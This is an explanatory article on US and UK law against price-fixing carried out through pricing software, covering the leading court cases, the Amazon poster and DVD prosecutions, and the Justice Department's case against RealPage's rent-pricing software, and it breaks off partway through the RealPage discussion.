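# Price-fixing by algorithm: what the rent-software and online-retail cases teach about AI agents that coordinate

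## When does the law treat matching prices as an agreement?

Price-fixing is an agreement among competing sellers about the prices they will charge. In algorithmic price-fixing, the sellers use a pricing algorithm to reach or carry out that agreement. A pricing algorithm is any software that recommends or sets prices, whether it follows fixed rules or learns from data. Landlords, hotels and online retailers use such software. Some firms have begun to leave pricing entirely to a pricing agent, an AI system that chooses its own strategy and sets prices on the firm's behalf. These agents are usually built on language models.

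When rival sellers use these tools, their prices can move together and settle above the competitive level. American antitrust law forbids agreements that produce this outcome, but not the outcome itself, so a court that sees matching prices has to work out how the sellers came to match. Judges developed their methods for this long before pricing software existed, in disputes over cinemas, weedkiller, television sets, cigarettes and telephone lines, and they apply the same methods to software today.

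### What Section 1 forbids

The founding statute is the U.S. *Sherman Act* of 1890. Its Section 1 outlaws every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade between the states or with foreign countries. A violation is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. People and firms injured by a violation can also sue for three times their losses.

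Contracts, combinations and conspiracies are all things that people do together, so one firm cannot break Section 1 by itself. A seller who decides alone to charge a very high price has not violated it. (Section 2 covers a single firm that monopolises a market, which is a separate offence.)

Read literally, Section 1 would outlaw most of commerce, because every contract restrains the people who sign it. Courts therefore condemn only unreasonable restraints, which they identify using two tests. Judge Bea (2025) sets out both in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, a federal appeals decision about hotel pricing software. Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement because of its type. Competitors who agreed to fix prices or divide up a market lose as soon as the plaintiff proves the agreement, even if the price was fair. Under the rule of reason, the court studies the particular business,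 the history of the restraint and the reason for it, and asks whether the agreement substantially harms competition in a defined market. Defendants usually prefer this slower inquiry.

The test a court applies depends largely on the parties' relationship. An agreement between competitors is horizontal, and horizontal price-fixing falls under the per se rule. An agreement between firms at different levels of a supply chain, such as a manufacturer and a shop, is vertical, and courts now judge vertical agreements by the rule of reason. For most of the twentieth century, a manufacturer that bound its distributors to a minimum resale price broke the law per se. The Supreme Court changed that rule in 2007.

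An agreement can count as price-fixing even if it doesn't bind anyone to a price. Bea recalls a 1960 case in which the same appeals court upheld the conviction of a California association of car dealers that had circulated a price list to its members. No dealer had to charge the listed price, but their agreement to use it as a starting point was enough for a conviction.

### Why watching a rival's price is lawful

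In a simple example, two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each posts its price on a sign the other can see. Each sells 1,000 gallons a day at a profit of 30 cents a gallon, or $300. If one owner cut the price by 5 cents and the rival did nothing, the cut might draw 400 gallons a day from the rival, and the owner's profit would rise to $350 (1,400 gallons at 25 cents). But the rival will see the cut and match it within the hour, the customers will drift back, and both stations will end up selling 1,000 gallons at 25 cents, for $250. So the owner leaves the price alone. An owner can also test an increase by posting a higher price in the morning and taking it down by noon if the other station has not followed.

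Neither owner has promised the other anything. Their matching prices are parallel conduct, which means that rivals act alike for whatever reason. Here the reason is tacit coordination, in which each owner keeps the price up by anticipating how the other will react. Economists study this pattern with the theory of repeated games.

Cigarette makers did much the same on a national scale. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993) describes six firms that raised their list prices together twice a year, regardless of inflation, costs or demand. In June 1985 one of the six, Liggett, raised its price for generic cigarettes, and the others followed some months later. That December Brown & Williamson announced another increase, but withdrew it when its rivals did not follow. The Court accepted that the industry's prices had probably been above the competitive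 level for decades, but did not attribute them to unlawful conduct. In 1946, by contrast, it had upheld conspiracy convictions against leading tobacco companies.

The law is lenient here partly because the statute requires an agreement, and partly because parallel conduct is poor evidence of one. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly*, Justice Souter (2007) pointed out that parallel conduct is consistent with a conspiracy but equally consistent with rational firms drawing the same conclusions from the same market. Two petrol stations that both raise their prices the morning after crude oil jumps have behaved as competitors should. A remedy would also be difficult, since a court could hardly order the owner of a petrol station not to look across the road. Bea writes that antitrust law does not require a business to ignore information because its competitors have it too. Scholars still argue over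 whether the law should cover tacit coordination.

The Court also had little reason to worry about tacit coordination because it thought effective coordination was difficult to achieve. In *Brooke Group*, it reasoned that firms that aren't allowed to talk to each other must rely on ambiguous signals, which rivals can misread, especially when market conditions change. That seems a fair judgement about managers who revise a list price twice a year, but it is less obviously true of software like the hotel program in *Gibson*, which could take in competitors' public prices and recommended new room rates at least once a day.

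The word "tacit" has two meanings in this area. In *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp.* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court said the crucial question was whether the defendants' conduct came from independent decision or "from an agreement, tacit or express". A tacit agreement in this sense is a real agreement that nobody put into words, such as a nod across a table, and it is as illegal as a signed one. Economists, however, use "tacit collusion" for cases where there is no agreement at all, as with the two petrol stations. *Brooke Group* follows the economists' usage and describes tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Souter quotes from both opinions in a single paragraph. Readers of judgments and papers on pricing software therefore have to check which meaning the writer intends. "Tacit coordination" is the safer name for the lawful kind.

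### How a court infers an agreement

Firms that fix prices rarely write down their agreement, and courts do not require a written one. *The Seminal Conspiracy Cases*, a set of law-course notes, reprints a judicial passage under which a court can find a conspiracy in "a course of dealings or other circumstances". Deciding which circumstances are enough is difficult because an unspoken agreement and tacit coordination can produce identical prices.

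The classic example of a court inferring an agreement comes from the film business. Interstate Circuit and an allied chain dominated the cinemas of several Texas cities. Quimbee's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States*, a summary for law students, recounts that Interstate's manager, O'Donnell, made two demands of the eight companies that distributed 75 percent of first-run films. They were to require the cheaper cinemas that showed films after their first run to charge at least a minimum ticket price, and to forbid those cinemas from showing the films in double bills. According to another student summary, StudyBuddy Pro's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States*, each letter making these demands gave the addresses of all eight distributors, so every distributor could see who else had received the proposal. All eight went along with it.

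In *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939), the U.S. Supreme Court inferred an agreement among the distributors from their conduct, although the government had no direct proof of one. The Court held that competitors form an unlawful conspiracy when they accept an invitation to join a plan, knowing that it calls for them to act together and will necessarily restrain trade. Once the government had presented its evidence, the distributors had to rebut it. They offered weak evidence when they could have offered strong evidence, and the Court counted that against them.

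A distributor that accepted the terms alone would have risked losing the cheaper cinemas' business to the other seven. If all eight imposed the same terms, those cinemas would have had few other places to get films. Lawyers use the term "plus factors" for facts like this, which go beyond the parallel conduct itself and let a court infer an agreement. One example is conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone.

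*Theatre Enterprises* also concerned film distributors who all acted alike, but there the jury did not infer an agreement. The Crest, a new cinema six miles from the centre of Baltimore, asked the distributors for first-run films. They all refused and kept their first runs for the eight cinemas downtown. But the Crest's owner had approached them separately, and the jury believed the commercial reasons each gave for refusing. The Crest drew on an area less than a tenth as large as a downtown cinema's, and it competed with the downtown cinemas closely enough that none of them would have agreed to open a film at the same time as it did.

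On appeal, the Crest's owner argued that the judge should have decided the question in its favour instead of leaving it to the jury, because such uniform refusals could only mean conspiracy and the same distributors had conspired over film releases a few years earlier. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a jury may treat parallel behaviour as evidence of agreement, but that such behaviour does not prove agreement conclusively and is not an offence in itself. The earlier conspiracy was not conclusive either, because the findings in that case did not concern Baltimore or the months at issue.

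The U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Spray-Rite Service Corp.* (1984) set a more exact test for inferring an agreement. Spray-Rite, a family firm that sold weedkiller at a discount, lost its distributorship after rival distributors complained to Monsanto about its prices. The appeals court considered complaints followed by a termination enough to show a conspiracy. The Supreme Court found this too loose, because distributors routinely complain about discounters and manufacturers have legitimate reasons to hear from their distributors. A plaintiff must offer evidence that tends to exclude the possibility of independent action and that points to "a conscious commitment to a common scheme".

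Spray-Rite still won because it had stronger evidence than the complaints. A Monsanto manager testified that the company had warned price-cutting distributors that they would not get enough of a new corn weedkiller unless they kept to the suggested price. When one refused, Monsanto complained to the distributor's parent company, which told the distributor to comply. The distributor then told Monsanto that it would charge the suggested price. In a footnote that is important for software that suggests prices, the Court added that following a suggested price does not amount to a meeting of minds. A case like Spray-Rite's also requires evidence that the manufacturer sought the distributor's assent and that the distributor communicated it.

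Some apparent plus factors do not help to show an agreement. Given how the rival would respond to a price cut, the petrol-station owner's best move is to hold the price, with or without an understanding. A plaintiff might still call this an act against self-interest, because the owner seems to be turning customers away. Souter cites a leading treatise for the behaviour that does count, which is behaviour that would probably not result from chance, from a common stimulus or from "mere interdependence unaided by an advance understanding among the parties". This is probably the hardest part of the doctrine to apply, because the more closely rivals watch each other, the more of their conduct interdependence can explain.

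### Hubs, spokes and rims

In the Texas case the competitors dealt with a cinema chain, and apparently not with one another. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The hub is a common supplier, customer or vendor; the spokes are its separate dealings with each competitor; and the rim is the agreement among the competitors. Bea explains that a court judges these agreements separately, and that the per se rule can apply to the horizontal agreement around the rim, while the rule of reason applies to the vertical agreements along the spokes.

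Suppose one wholesaler supplies both petrol stations and suggests the same pump price to each. If each owner adopts it because it looks profitable, without any understanding about what the other will do, there are two spokes and no rim. Now suppose the wholesaler also tells each owner that the other has received the same suggestion, and that the price will hold only if both adopt it. If both then post it, a court could infer a rim, much as the court did from O'Donnell's letter, even though the prices may be the same as in the first case.

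A plaintiff who cannot show the rim cannot rely on the per se rule. Bea quoted an appeals court's statement that "a wheel without a rim is not a single conspiracy", though the separate vertical agreements may still be unlawful if they harm competition. A software vendor with many competing clients is an obvious candidate for a hub. Bea had no doubt that competing hotels would violate Section 1 if they agreed among themselves to follow a vendor's recommendations, even if each hotel remained free to reject them. Courts have found it much harder to say what should count as evidence of such an agreement.

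### What each stage of a lawsuit tests

A civil antitrust case can end at several stages, and the plaintiff needs more evidence at each later one. The defendants usually begin with a motion to dismiss, in which they ask the judge to throw out the case based on the complaint alone. The judge assumes that every factual allegation is true, even if it looks doubtful, and decides whether those facts would make an agreement plausible.

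That standard comes from *Twombly*. Customers sued the four regional telephone companies that allegedly controlled at least 90 percent of local service in the 48 contiguous states. They claimed that all four had obstructed new competitors and stayed out of one another's territory. They also cited one chief executive's remark that entering a neighbour's territory might be "a good way to turn a quick dollar" but that this did not make it right. The Court ordered the case dismissed. A complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, and these facts were merely consistent with one, since each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers.

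Souter stressed that a claim can be plausible without being probable, so a complaint may go forward even if the judge suspects that the plaintiffs will never prove it. Both sides in the case accepted that parallel conduct would suggest an agreement strongly enough if, for example, several competitors made "complex and historically unprecedented changes in pricing structure" at the very same time for no other discernible reason. The Court set the bar where it did largely because of the burden of discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery can account for as much as 90 percent of the cost of a lawsuit, and defendants may pay to settle even a weak claim to avoid it.

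A judge who refuses to dismiss a case has not yet decided what the defendants did. If the defendants then settle, no court will ever decide whether there was an agreement. This matters when reading the pricing-software cases because much of what courts have written about them comes from rulings on motions to dismiss.

After discovery, the defendants can ask for summary judgment, and the judge decides whether a rational jury could find for the plaintiffs on the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the *Monsanto* test at this stage in *Matsushita Electric Industrial Co., Ltd. v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1986). Zenith, an American television maker, accused 21 Japanese and Japanese-owned companies of conspiring for some twenty years to sell at a loss in the United States until their American rivals collapsed. The Court found this implausible, by five votes to four, because the supposed conspirators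 would have borne two decades of losses while Zenith and another American firm, RCA, still had the two largest shares of the market. It held that a plaintiff whose claim makes no economic sense needs more persuasive evidence than usual, and that conduct equally consistent with lawful competition and conspiracy is not enough on its own to get the case to a jury.

How much of this applies to a case about high prices is debatable. The Court was especially worried about punishing price cuts, which antitrust law exists to encourage. A plan to raise prices together makes economic sense, so plaintiffs who allege one should have less trouble showing a believable motive. They still have to produce evidence that tends to exclude independent action, which may be the main obstacle when the firms' software reacts to public prices.

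At trial, a jury, or a judge sitting without one, decides what happened. Civil plaintiffs must show that an agreement was more likely than not, while criminal prosecutors must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. A judge can still set aside a jury's verdict if the evidence does not support it. In *Brooke Group*, Liggett sued Brown & Williamson for selling generic cigarettes below cost, arguing that the losses would pressure Liggett to raise its own prices and restore tacit coordination across the industry. After a 115-day trial, the jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million, tripled under antitrust law to $148.8 million. The trial judge set the verdict aside, and the Supreme Court agreed, because the evidence could not support a reasonable inference that the cigarette makers were likely to raise generic prices above the competitive level.

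## How did prosecutors prove price-fixing by software on online marketplaces?

The U.S. Department of Justice brought its first price-fixing prosecution over an online marketplace in April 2015. The defendant, David Topkins, had been a director at a Californian company that sold posters, prints and framed art. The company sold partly through Amazon Marketplace, where outside sellers list goods on Amazon's website and set their own prices. The company and some of its rivals used commercially available pricing software. Topkins admitted that the sellers had discussed prices and agreed on them, so the prosecutors did not have to infer an agreement from the prices.

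### The case against David Topkins

*United States of America v. David Topkins, Information* (2015), the U.S. Department of Justice's formal charge, describes a conspiracy that ran from about September 2013 to January 2014. Topkins and people at other firms discussed the prices of certain posters and agreed to raise and stabilise them. They then agreed to use particular pricing algorithms so that their prices would change together, and Topkins wrote code that made his company's software follow the agreement. The sellers also exchanged information about prices and sales, partly to check that everyone was complying and that the algorithms worked.

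Topkins agreed to plead guilty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. David Topkins, Plea Agreement* (2015) lists three elements of the offence: the conspiracy existed, Topkins knowingly joined it, and it occurred in or affected interstate commerce. None of them involves software. Under the per se rule, prosecutors also did not have to show that buyers had paid more. The facts Topkins admitted include the algorithms but not the code he wrote, which was evidently unnecessary for a conviction.

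Both sides put the affected sales at only $575,000. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, that meant 6 to 12 months in prison and a fine of $20,000 to $28,750. Prosecutors agreed to recommend the minimum fine, and to ask for a sentence below the guideline range if Topkins gave them substantial help in their investigation of the poster trade. Bill Baer, then head of the U.S. Department of Justice's Antitrust Division, said in the department's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing* that the division would not tolerate anticompetitive conduct, whether it took place in a "smoke-filled room" or through complex pricing algorithms.

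The algorithms may have been fairly simple. According to the charge, the software collected rivals' prices for a product and applied rules the seller had set.

### How two rules can hold a price

Repricing software automatically adjusts a seller's prices in response to rivals' prices, which someone who sells thousands of products can't do by hand. The seller connects the program to an Amazon account, sets a minimum and a maximum price for each product, and chooses a rule, such as undercutting the cheapest rival by a fixed amount. The program collects other sellers' current prices on the same product listing, calculates the price the rule requires, and posts it if it falls within the limits. One program that British investigators examined repeated this every 15 minutes. Sellers could also add rivals to its "ignore list" so that it stopped reacting to their prices.

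Suppose Ann and Ben sell the same poster on one Amazon listing. Each pays $4 per poster, sets a minimum price of $5 and a maximum of $10, and uses a program that undercuts the cheapest rival by 10 cents. Both start at $10. Ben's program cuts to $9.90, Ann's cuts to $9.80, and so on. With one cut every 15 minutes, the price reaches $5 in twelve and a half hours and stays there. If 100 people a day buy the poster at that price, half from each seller, each seller makes a profit of $50 a day.

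Now Ann and Ben agree to stop undercutting each other. Ben puts Ann on his ignore list. With nobody left to undercut, his program raises his price to its $10 maximum. Ann adds a rule that matches Ben's price whenever he is the cheapest seller, so her price rises to $10 as well. Even if only 60 people a day will pay that much, each seller now earns $180 a day (30 posters at a profit of $6). If a third seller arrives and stays at $8, both programs undercut the newcomer and settle at $7.90. When the newcomer sells out, Ben's price returns to $10 and Ann's follows, without either of them having changed the software since they set it up.

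Both rules are ordinary settings. If Ann and Ben had chosen them without any contact, the poster would still cost $10, but this would be lawful parallel conduct. An investigator could not tell from the price history alone whether they had agreed.

### Trod, GB eye and the software that kept breaking

In August 2015 a federal grand jury indicted a second poster seller, Trod Limited of Birmingham, England, together with Daniel Aston, its director and part owner. The allegations in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Daniel William Aston and Trod Limited, Indictment* (2015) closely follow the Topkins charge, with the same dates, similar conversations and the same agreement to adopt specific algorithms. According to the Department of Justice, the aim was to show online shoppers the same price for the same product.

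Trod pleaded guilty in August 2016. Aston remained a fugitive until Spanish police arrested him in May 2018. He spent more than five months in custody there, pleaded guilty in January 2019 and received a six-month sentence with credit for that time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Pleads Guilty to Price Fixing; Sentenced to Six Months*.

Because the defendants pleaded guilty, the American filings contain little of the underlying evidence. A British case about Trod's sales on Amazon's UK site contains far more. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, found that Trod had a similar arrangement there with GB eye, a poster producer in Sheffield, from March 2011 until at least July 2015. The CMA's *Case 50223* (2016) quotes the two firms' emails at length.

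GB eye supplied posters to Trod and also competed with it for shoppers on Amazon. Trod complained that GB eye was undercutting it, and GB eye did not want to lose a large customer. At first GB eye eased off its price cuts, but its orders fell from 416 on one Monday to 231 on the next, and it evidently needed something in return. On 24 March 2011 the GB eye employee who ran online sales told a senior employee at Trod that GB eye had raised its prices on a trial list of products, and that "we need to see your prices go up to ours" before it would raise any more. The next day he told his colleagues that Trod had agreed not to undercut GB eye, and that the plan was to "put prices up and share the sales".

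The agreement applied only where no third seller was cheaper. If Trod charged £3.99 and nobody charged less, GB eye charged £3.99 too. If a third seller charged £3.75, GB eye could undercut that seller, even though this meant charging less than Trod. Each firm also kept its own minimum price, which GB eye's employee said it never shared.

GB eye found it laborious to follow Trod's prices by hand. Its employee had heard about repricing software from Trod, and in April he bought a program. As in the example above, Trod put GB eye on its ignore list, and GB eye entered Trod's Amazon seller number into "rule 55", which matched a named seller's price if that seller was the cheapest. On the day the program went live, the employee reported that GB eye's price equalled Trod's on 99 percent of listings.

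Under these rules, when only the two firms sold a product, Trod's program ignored GB eye and could raise the price to Trod's maximum. If GB eye's maximum was lower, GB eye ended up cheaper without breaking any promise. Trod therefore needed to know GB eye's maximum prices. In June 2011 its senior employee complained that GB eye's mini posters were too cheap and gave Trod's maximum, £5.09 including shipping. GB eye's employee replied that GB eye charged at most £4.24, but that he was happy to raise that limit.

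The software also failed repeatedly, and each failure led to more emails. In August 2012 GB eye began undercutting Trod, and its employee explained in writing that Amazon had changed its data feed. The program could no longer read sellers' identity numbers, so the rule for matching Trod stopped working. A month later Trod's senior employee wrote that GB eye was undercutting on nearly all posters, "so presume your software is broken, so had to remove you from ignore list". A fault in a rival's program looks like cheating from the outside. GB eye's employee kept asking Trod for screenshots to find out what had gone wrong.

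That October he protested that he had no reason to cheat, since he knew Trod would respond by switching off its software and undercutting GB eye. The same threat would deter Ann from cheating. She could take all 60 customers and earn $354 in a day by pricing at $9.90. But if Ben then removed her from his ignore list and the price fell to $5, she would be worse off overall by the second day at that price. The petrol-station owners faced a similar threat, but Trod and GB eye had also made promises, and they discussed both the promises and the threat by email.

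The CMA found few or no emails for some periods. GB eye's employee suggested that this might be because everything was working as planned. If a pair of programs never broke down, investigators might find little evidence beyond the messages from the first few weeks.

The CMA also used the software companies' records. On 16 April 2015 Trod and GB eye arranged a telephone call for four o'clock. At 4:46 a Trod employee emailed Trod's software company with GB eye's seller number and the subject line "Please put on ignore list". Thirteen minutes later GB eye's employee thanked Trod for a message that read "Reset our end". The CMA had no record of what anyone said on the call, but inferred from the timing that the firms had found a fault in the arrangement and fixed it.

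The CMA obtained much of this evidence because GB eye reported the arrangement. Under the CMA's leniency policy, a firm that confesses to a cartel and cooperates can escape a fine. GB eye obtained provisional immunity in July 2015, three months after the Topkins charge, and that charge may have prompted it to come forward. It gave the CMA a statement, documents and a copy of its computer data, and three of its staff gave interviews. In December 2015, the CMA searched Trod's premises on the same day that British police carried out searches for the American investigation. Trod, by then insolvent, admitted the infringement in July 2016. The CMA (2016) fined Trod £163,371, and GB eye paid no fine.

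British law prohibits both agreements and "concerted practices", so the CMA could prove either. In a concerted practice, as defined in the European case law that British law drew on, firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, but without reaching an agreement. This requires direct or indirect contact between them, so it doesn't cover two sellers who merely watch each other's prices. The emails met both definitions, so the CMA did not have to choose between them. It also did not have to measure any effect on prices, because an agreement between competitors not to undercut each other is unlawful by its nature.

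### The DVD and Blu-ray sellers

The Justice Department's next group of Amazon cases involved DVDs and Blu-ray discs. According to the department's *Two Individuals and Four Companies Indicted for Price Fixing DVDs*, the conspiracy lasted from at least October 2016 to October 2019. Six people and four companies eventually pleaded guilty.

The first was David Camp, who ran an Amazon storefront from Sweetwater, Tennessee. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. David Camp, Information* (2021) alleged that the sellers agreed on minimum prices, monitored other prices on Amazon, and communicated by email, text and phone. Camp's affected sales were at least $500,000, according to *United States of America v. David Camp, Plea Agreement* (2021). Another seller, Morris Sutton, accepted that he had been a leader or organiser, and admitted in *United States of America v. Morris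 Sutton, Plea Agreement* (2021) that he had asked a storefront in Sweetwater to raise its prices.

None of these three documents mentions pricing software. Neither does the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of charges against two other sellers, Victor Btesh and Bruce Fish, or its announcement of their guilty pleas, *Two Amazon Marketplace Sellers and Four Companies Plead Guilty to Price Fixing*. The sellers may have used repricing programs, but prosecutors do not seem to have needed to prove that to make the case.

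The punishments were at least as severe as in the poster cases. In August 2023 Btesh received 18 months in prison and a $38,000 fine, and his three companies received fines of about $344,000 in total, according to *Five Amazon Marketplace Sellers And Four Amazon Marketplace Companies Sentenced*, an announcement from the USPS Office of Inspector General, which helped investigate. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Seller Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison for Price Fixing* (2023) reported that another defendant received six months in prison and six months of home confinement.

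### What the guilty pleas left untested

The poster cases establish fairly firmly that sellers who agree to fix prices are as liable when a program sets the prices as when they change each one by hand. In both countries, the main evidence of an agreement was what people had said and written to one another, and the program settings corroborated it.

Since these defendants admitted what they had done, no court had to decide whether settings and prices could prove an agreement without the messages. A prosecutor could call Ben's ignore list a plus factor, because using it made no sense unless he expected Ann to stop undercutting him. Under her original rule, her program would have charged $9.90 against his $10 and taken every sale. GB eye's lost orders in March 2011 would support a similar argument. But Ben might answer that he had taken a risk, that Ann's program had matched his higher price,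 and that nobody had promised anything. It isn't obvious who would win, and the answer might depend on how soon after each other the two sellers changed their settings.

The programs in the poster cases also did only what people had told them. One person chose to match Trod, and another chose to ignore GB eye. The cases therefore didn't raise the question of who is responsible when a program learns on its own that undercutting a rival is unprofitable.

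The companies that supplied the software also avoided investigation. One supplier had helped GB eye's employee configure the program, including the rule that matched Trod's prices. The CMA considered investigating this supplier for facilitating the agreement, but decided that doing so was not an administrative priority.

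## How did the rent-pricing software work, and how did the cases end?

RealPage, the main defendant in the American rental-housing cases, is a company in Richardson, Texas, that sells apartment owners and managers software that recommends rents. The Justice Department and a group of states sued it in a North Carolina federal court in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. The poster sellers had made their agreement by email and then set up software to carry it out. The case against RealPage depends much more on the software itself and on the data that competing landlords fed into it.

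The amended complaint, printed in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), is the fullest public account of that software. It quotes many internal documents and some testimony, but the government's lawyers chose the quotations, and no court has tested them at trial.

### What the landlords supplied

RealPage had three pricing products. AI Revenue Management (AIRM) succeeded YieldStar, an earlier RealPage program, and used much of the same code. The third, Lease Rent Options (LRO), came from another company and worked differently. RealPage estimated that it had at least 80 percent of the market for this kind of software.

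Every landlord that used YieldStar or AIRM agreed to share its leasing records, which RealPage updated each night. The records showed the rent each tenant paid after discounts, the length of the lease, and the number of people who had visited a building or applied to live there. Competitors could not otherwise have seen most of this. A landlord's website shows the asking rent for an empty apartment, but it doesn't show that the last tenant negotiated a free month, and renewal offers are not public.

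RealPage also collected data through its other products, such as OneSite, which landlords use to manage their buildings. The contracts for these products gave it access to records from more than 16 million apartments, although only about 3 million were in buildings that used YieldStar or AIRM. A landlord that set its rents by hand could therefore be supplying data to a competitor's pricing software. For its market surveys, RealPage also made more than 50,000 calls a month to ask landlords about rents, discounts and occupancy.

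LRO relied mainly on data its users entered. Each week they added competitors' rents, which they found on public websites or sometimes got by asking the competitors. In a 2018 training presentation, RealPage told clients that it could not fill in these rents for them when the competitors also used LRO, because that "could be considered price collusion". The Justice Department argues that YieldStar and AIRM did what RealPage said it could not do for LRO users.

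### From the data to a day's rent

Suppose a landlord has a one-bedroom apartment to let, and five others like it are coming vacant in the same building. The steps below follow the complaint's description of AIRM, but the rents and lease counts are invented.

RealPage trained the models in AIRM, its rent-pricing software, on records of millions of leases, applications and visits at many landlords' buildings. Training produced parameters for predicting supply and demand, similar to the coefficients in a regression. RealPage used these parameters for clients across the country and usually retrained the models three or four times a year.

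Each night, AIRM calculated a rent for the floor plan, a group of similar apartments. It first identified the building's peers, generally nearby buildings with similar apartments and rents, and calculated the range of rents tenants there were actually paying. Say the range is $1,600 to $2,000, and the landlord has been charging $1,800, in the middle.

AIRM then forecast how many apartments would fall vacant and how many applications would arrive, and checked whether the landlord was signing leases as fast as predicted. If not, it recommended a change in the rent. AIRM could also recommend a change when the peers' rents moved, even if the landlord was on course to let all six apartments. If their range rose to between $1,650 and $2,050, for example, the middle would now be $1,850.

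To decide how much to change a rent, the software estimated how many leases the landlord would sign at each possible rent, based partly on competitors' leases. Say it predicted six leases at $1,800, six at $1,850 and four at $1,900. AIRM would recommend $1,850, because the landlord could charge $50 more and still fill every apartment. If a building had too little history, the software borrowed records from a similar building, called a surrogate. Two competing buildings with the same surrogates would get similar estimates, and so similar rents.

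The next morning, the property manager accepts $1,850. The software then prices the individual apartment. It adds $40 for a good view, which brings the rent to $1,890. It adds another $30 for a twelve-month lease, because too many other leases will end in the same month. A tenant who wants twelve months will pay $1,920, while one who accepts eleven or thirteen will pay $1,890. The surcharge spreads out vacancies so the landlord doesn't have to fill many apartments at once. AIRM's adjustment for lease length could only raise a rent, so a lease that would end in a month with few vacancies got no discount.

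Landlords could choose a setting called "market seasonality", which made the software count competitors' expiring leases as well as the landlord's own. RealPage strongly recommended it, and one of the country's largest landlords used it in 98 percent of its buildings. The setting affected the rent even if the manager rejected the software's recommendation. If the manager had kept the old $1,800 that day, the twelve-month price would still have been $1,870. The setting used data on when rivals' tenants would be free to leave, whereas the petrol-station owner in the earlier example could see only the price on the sign across the road.

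### How RealPage encouraged landlords to accept

Property managers could accept all of the day's recommendations at once, but had to reject them one at a time and give a specific business reason for each. A RealPage pricing adviser reviewed their choices. If a manager wanted to lower a rent that the software recommended raising, the adviser took the dispute to the manager's superior. Some landlords used their own staff as advisers, and RealPage trained and certified them.

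Landlords could also turn on auto-accept, which approved recommendations within set limits, by default a change of 3 percent in a day and 8 percent in a week. The $50 increase in the example is 2.8 percent, so it would have taken effect without approval from the landlord's staff. RealPage's training materials described the aim as "creating enough trust" that clients would eventually accept all recommendations. If a landlord was reluctant, RealPage trained advisers to suggest turning on auto-accept with a limit of zero. This had no immediate effect, but it meant the adviser later only had to persuade the landlord to widen the limit.

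It is hard to tell from the acceptance figures how much influence this gave the software. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the landlord's final rent was within 1 percent of it, and landlords accepted 40 to 50 percent of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. The Justice Department prefers wider measures, by which nearly 60 percent of final rents were within 2.5 percent of the recommendation and more than 85 percent were within 5 percent. But for a recommended rent of $1,850, the 5 percent range runs from about $1,758 to $1,942, and a competent manager without the software might often have chosen a rent in that range. A comparison with similar buildings that didn't use the software would be more informative.

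### The limits on price cuts

Now suppose demand weakens, and the landlord would have to charge $1,600 to fill all six apartments. The lowest rent among the peers is still $1,650, and the software never recommended less than the peers' minimum. A feature called "revenue protection" then reduced the number of leases the software aimed for. If five tenants would pay $1,750, the software would recommend $1,750 and leave the sixth apartment empty. The landlord would collect $8,750 a month instead of $9,600.

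Some landlords noticed that the software barely lowered rents when they had many apartments to fill. In June 2023 one complained to RealPage that "something in your model is broken". RealPage replied that the landlord would make more money by leasing fewer apartments at higher rents. That can be true. If a landlord with six apartments had to charge $1,400 to fill them all, it would collect $8,400. Five tenants at $1,750 would bring in $8,750, so a landlord acting alone might also choose to leave one apartment empty.

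However, a RealPage data scientist wrote that the model "really wants to reduce rent" and that the revenue-protection restriction kept it from doing so. If the restriction cost landlords money, a court could treat their use of it as a plus factor. The complaint contains evidence for both readings, and someone would need to examine the software's records to learn which situation was more common.

Two other features also favoured higher rents:

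- The "governor" compared the day's best rent with the previous day's. If the new rent would bring in more revenue, the software recommended it. If it would bring in less, the software recommended the recent average instead.
- "Sold-out mode" started once a landlord had reached its occupancy target, even if some apartments were still empty. From 2022 the software then recommended the highest rent among the peers, which would be $2,050 in the example. An earlier version had recommended 95 percent of the highest rent the landlord itself had recently achieved.

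RealPage also advised clients to stop offering "concessions", such as a free month's rent. One of its presentations showed that the share of apartments with concessions fell from about 30 percent in 2013 to under 15 percent in 2023. A stronger rental market could explain some of that fall.

### What the government alleged

The Justice Department made two claims under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The first is that landlords agreed to exchange information through RealPage, giving it their nonpublic data knowing that it would use the data to price competitors' apartments and that they would benefit from competitors' data in return. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), which explains its settlement with the landlord Willow Bridge, argues that landlords who can't see each other's data are likely to compete harder for tenants. This claim does not require the landlords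 to have agreed on any particular rent.

The second claim is that each landlord agreed with RealPage to use the software as designed, understanding that this would probably align its prices with its competitors'. In hub-and-spoke terms, these agreements are spokes. The complaint defines the local rental markets and argues that no benefit of the software outweighs the harm, as a plaintiff would under the rule of reason.

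Much of the evidence for this second claim is about what people expected the software to do. A RealPage executive explained the company's slogan, "a rising tide raises all ships", by saying there was "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in competing. The executive also testified that participating landlords would "likely move in unison". One landlord told RealPage that it had raised its rents by more than 25 percent within eleven months and had "brought the rest of the Comps rents up with us", meaning its competitors' rents.

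The landlords also talked to one another. RealPage held monthly meetings for users of its software. At one in May 2021, representatives of fifteen landlords spent about 15 minutes typing their plans for renewal rents and concessions into a group chat. After a discussion of how often they accepted the software's recommendations, a Willow Bridge representative asked, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation? :)". In Minnesota, when a manager at the landlord Greystar mentioned that another manager had held back information because of price-fixing laws, a competitor at Cushman & Wakefield replied, "That's a new one!"

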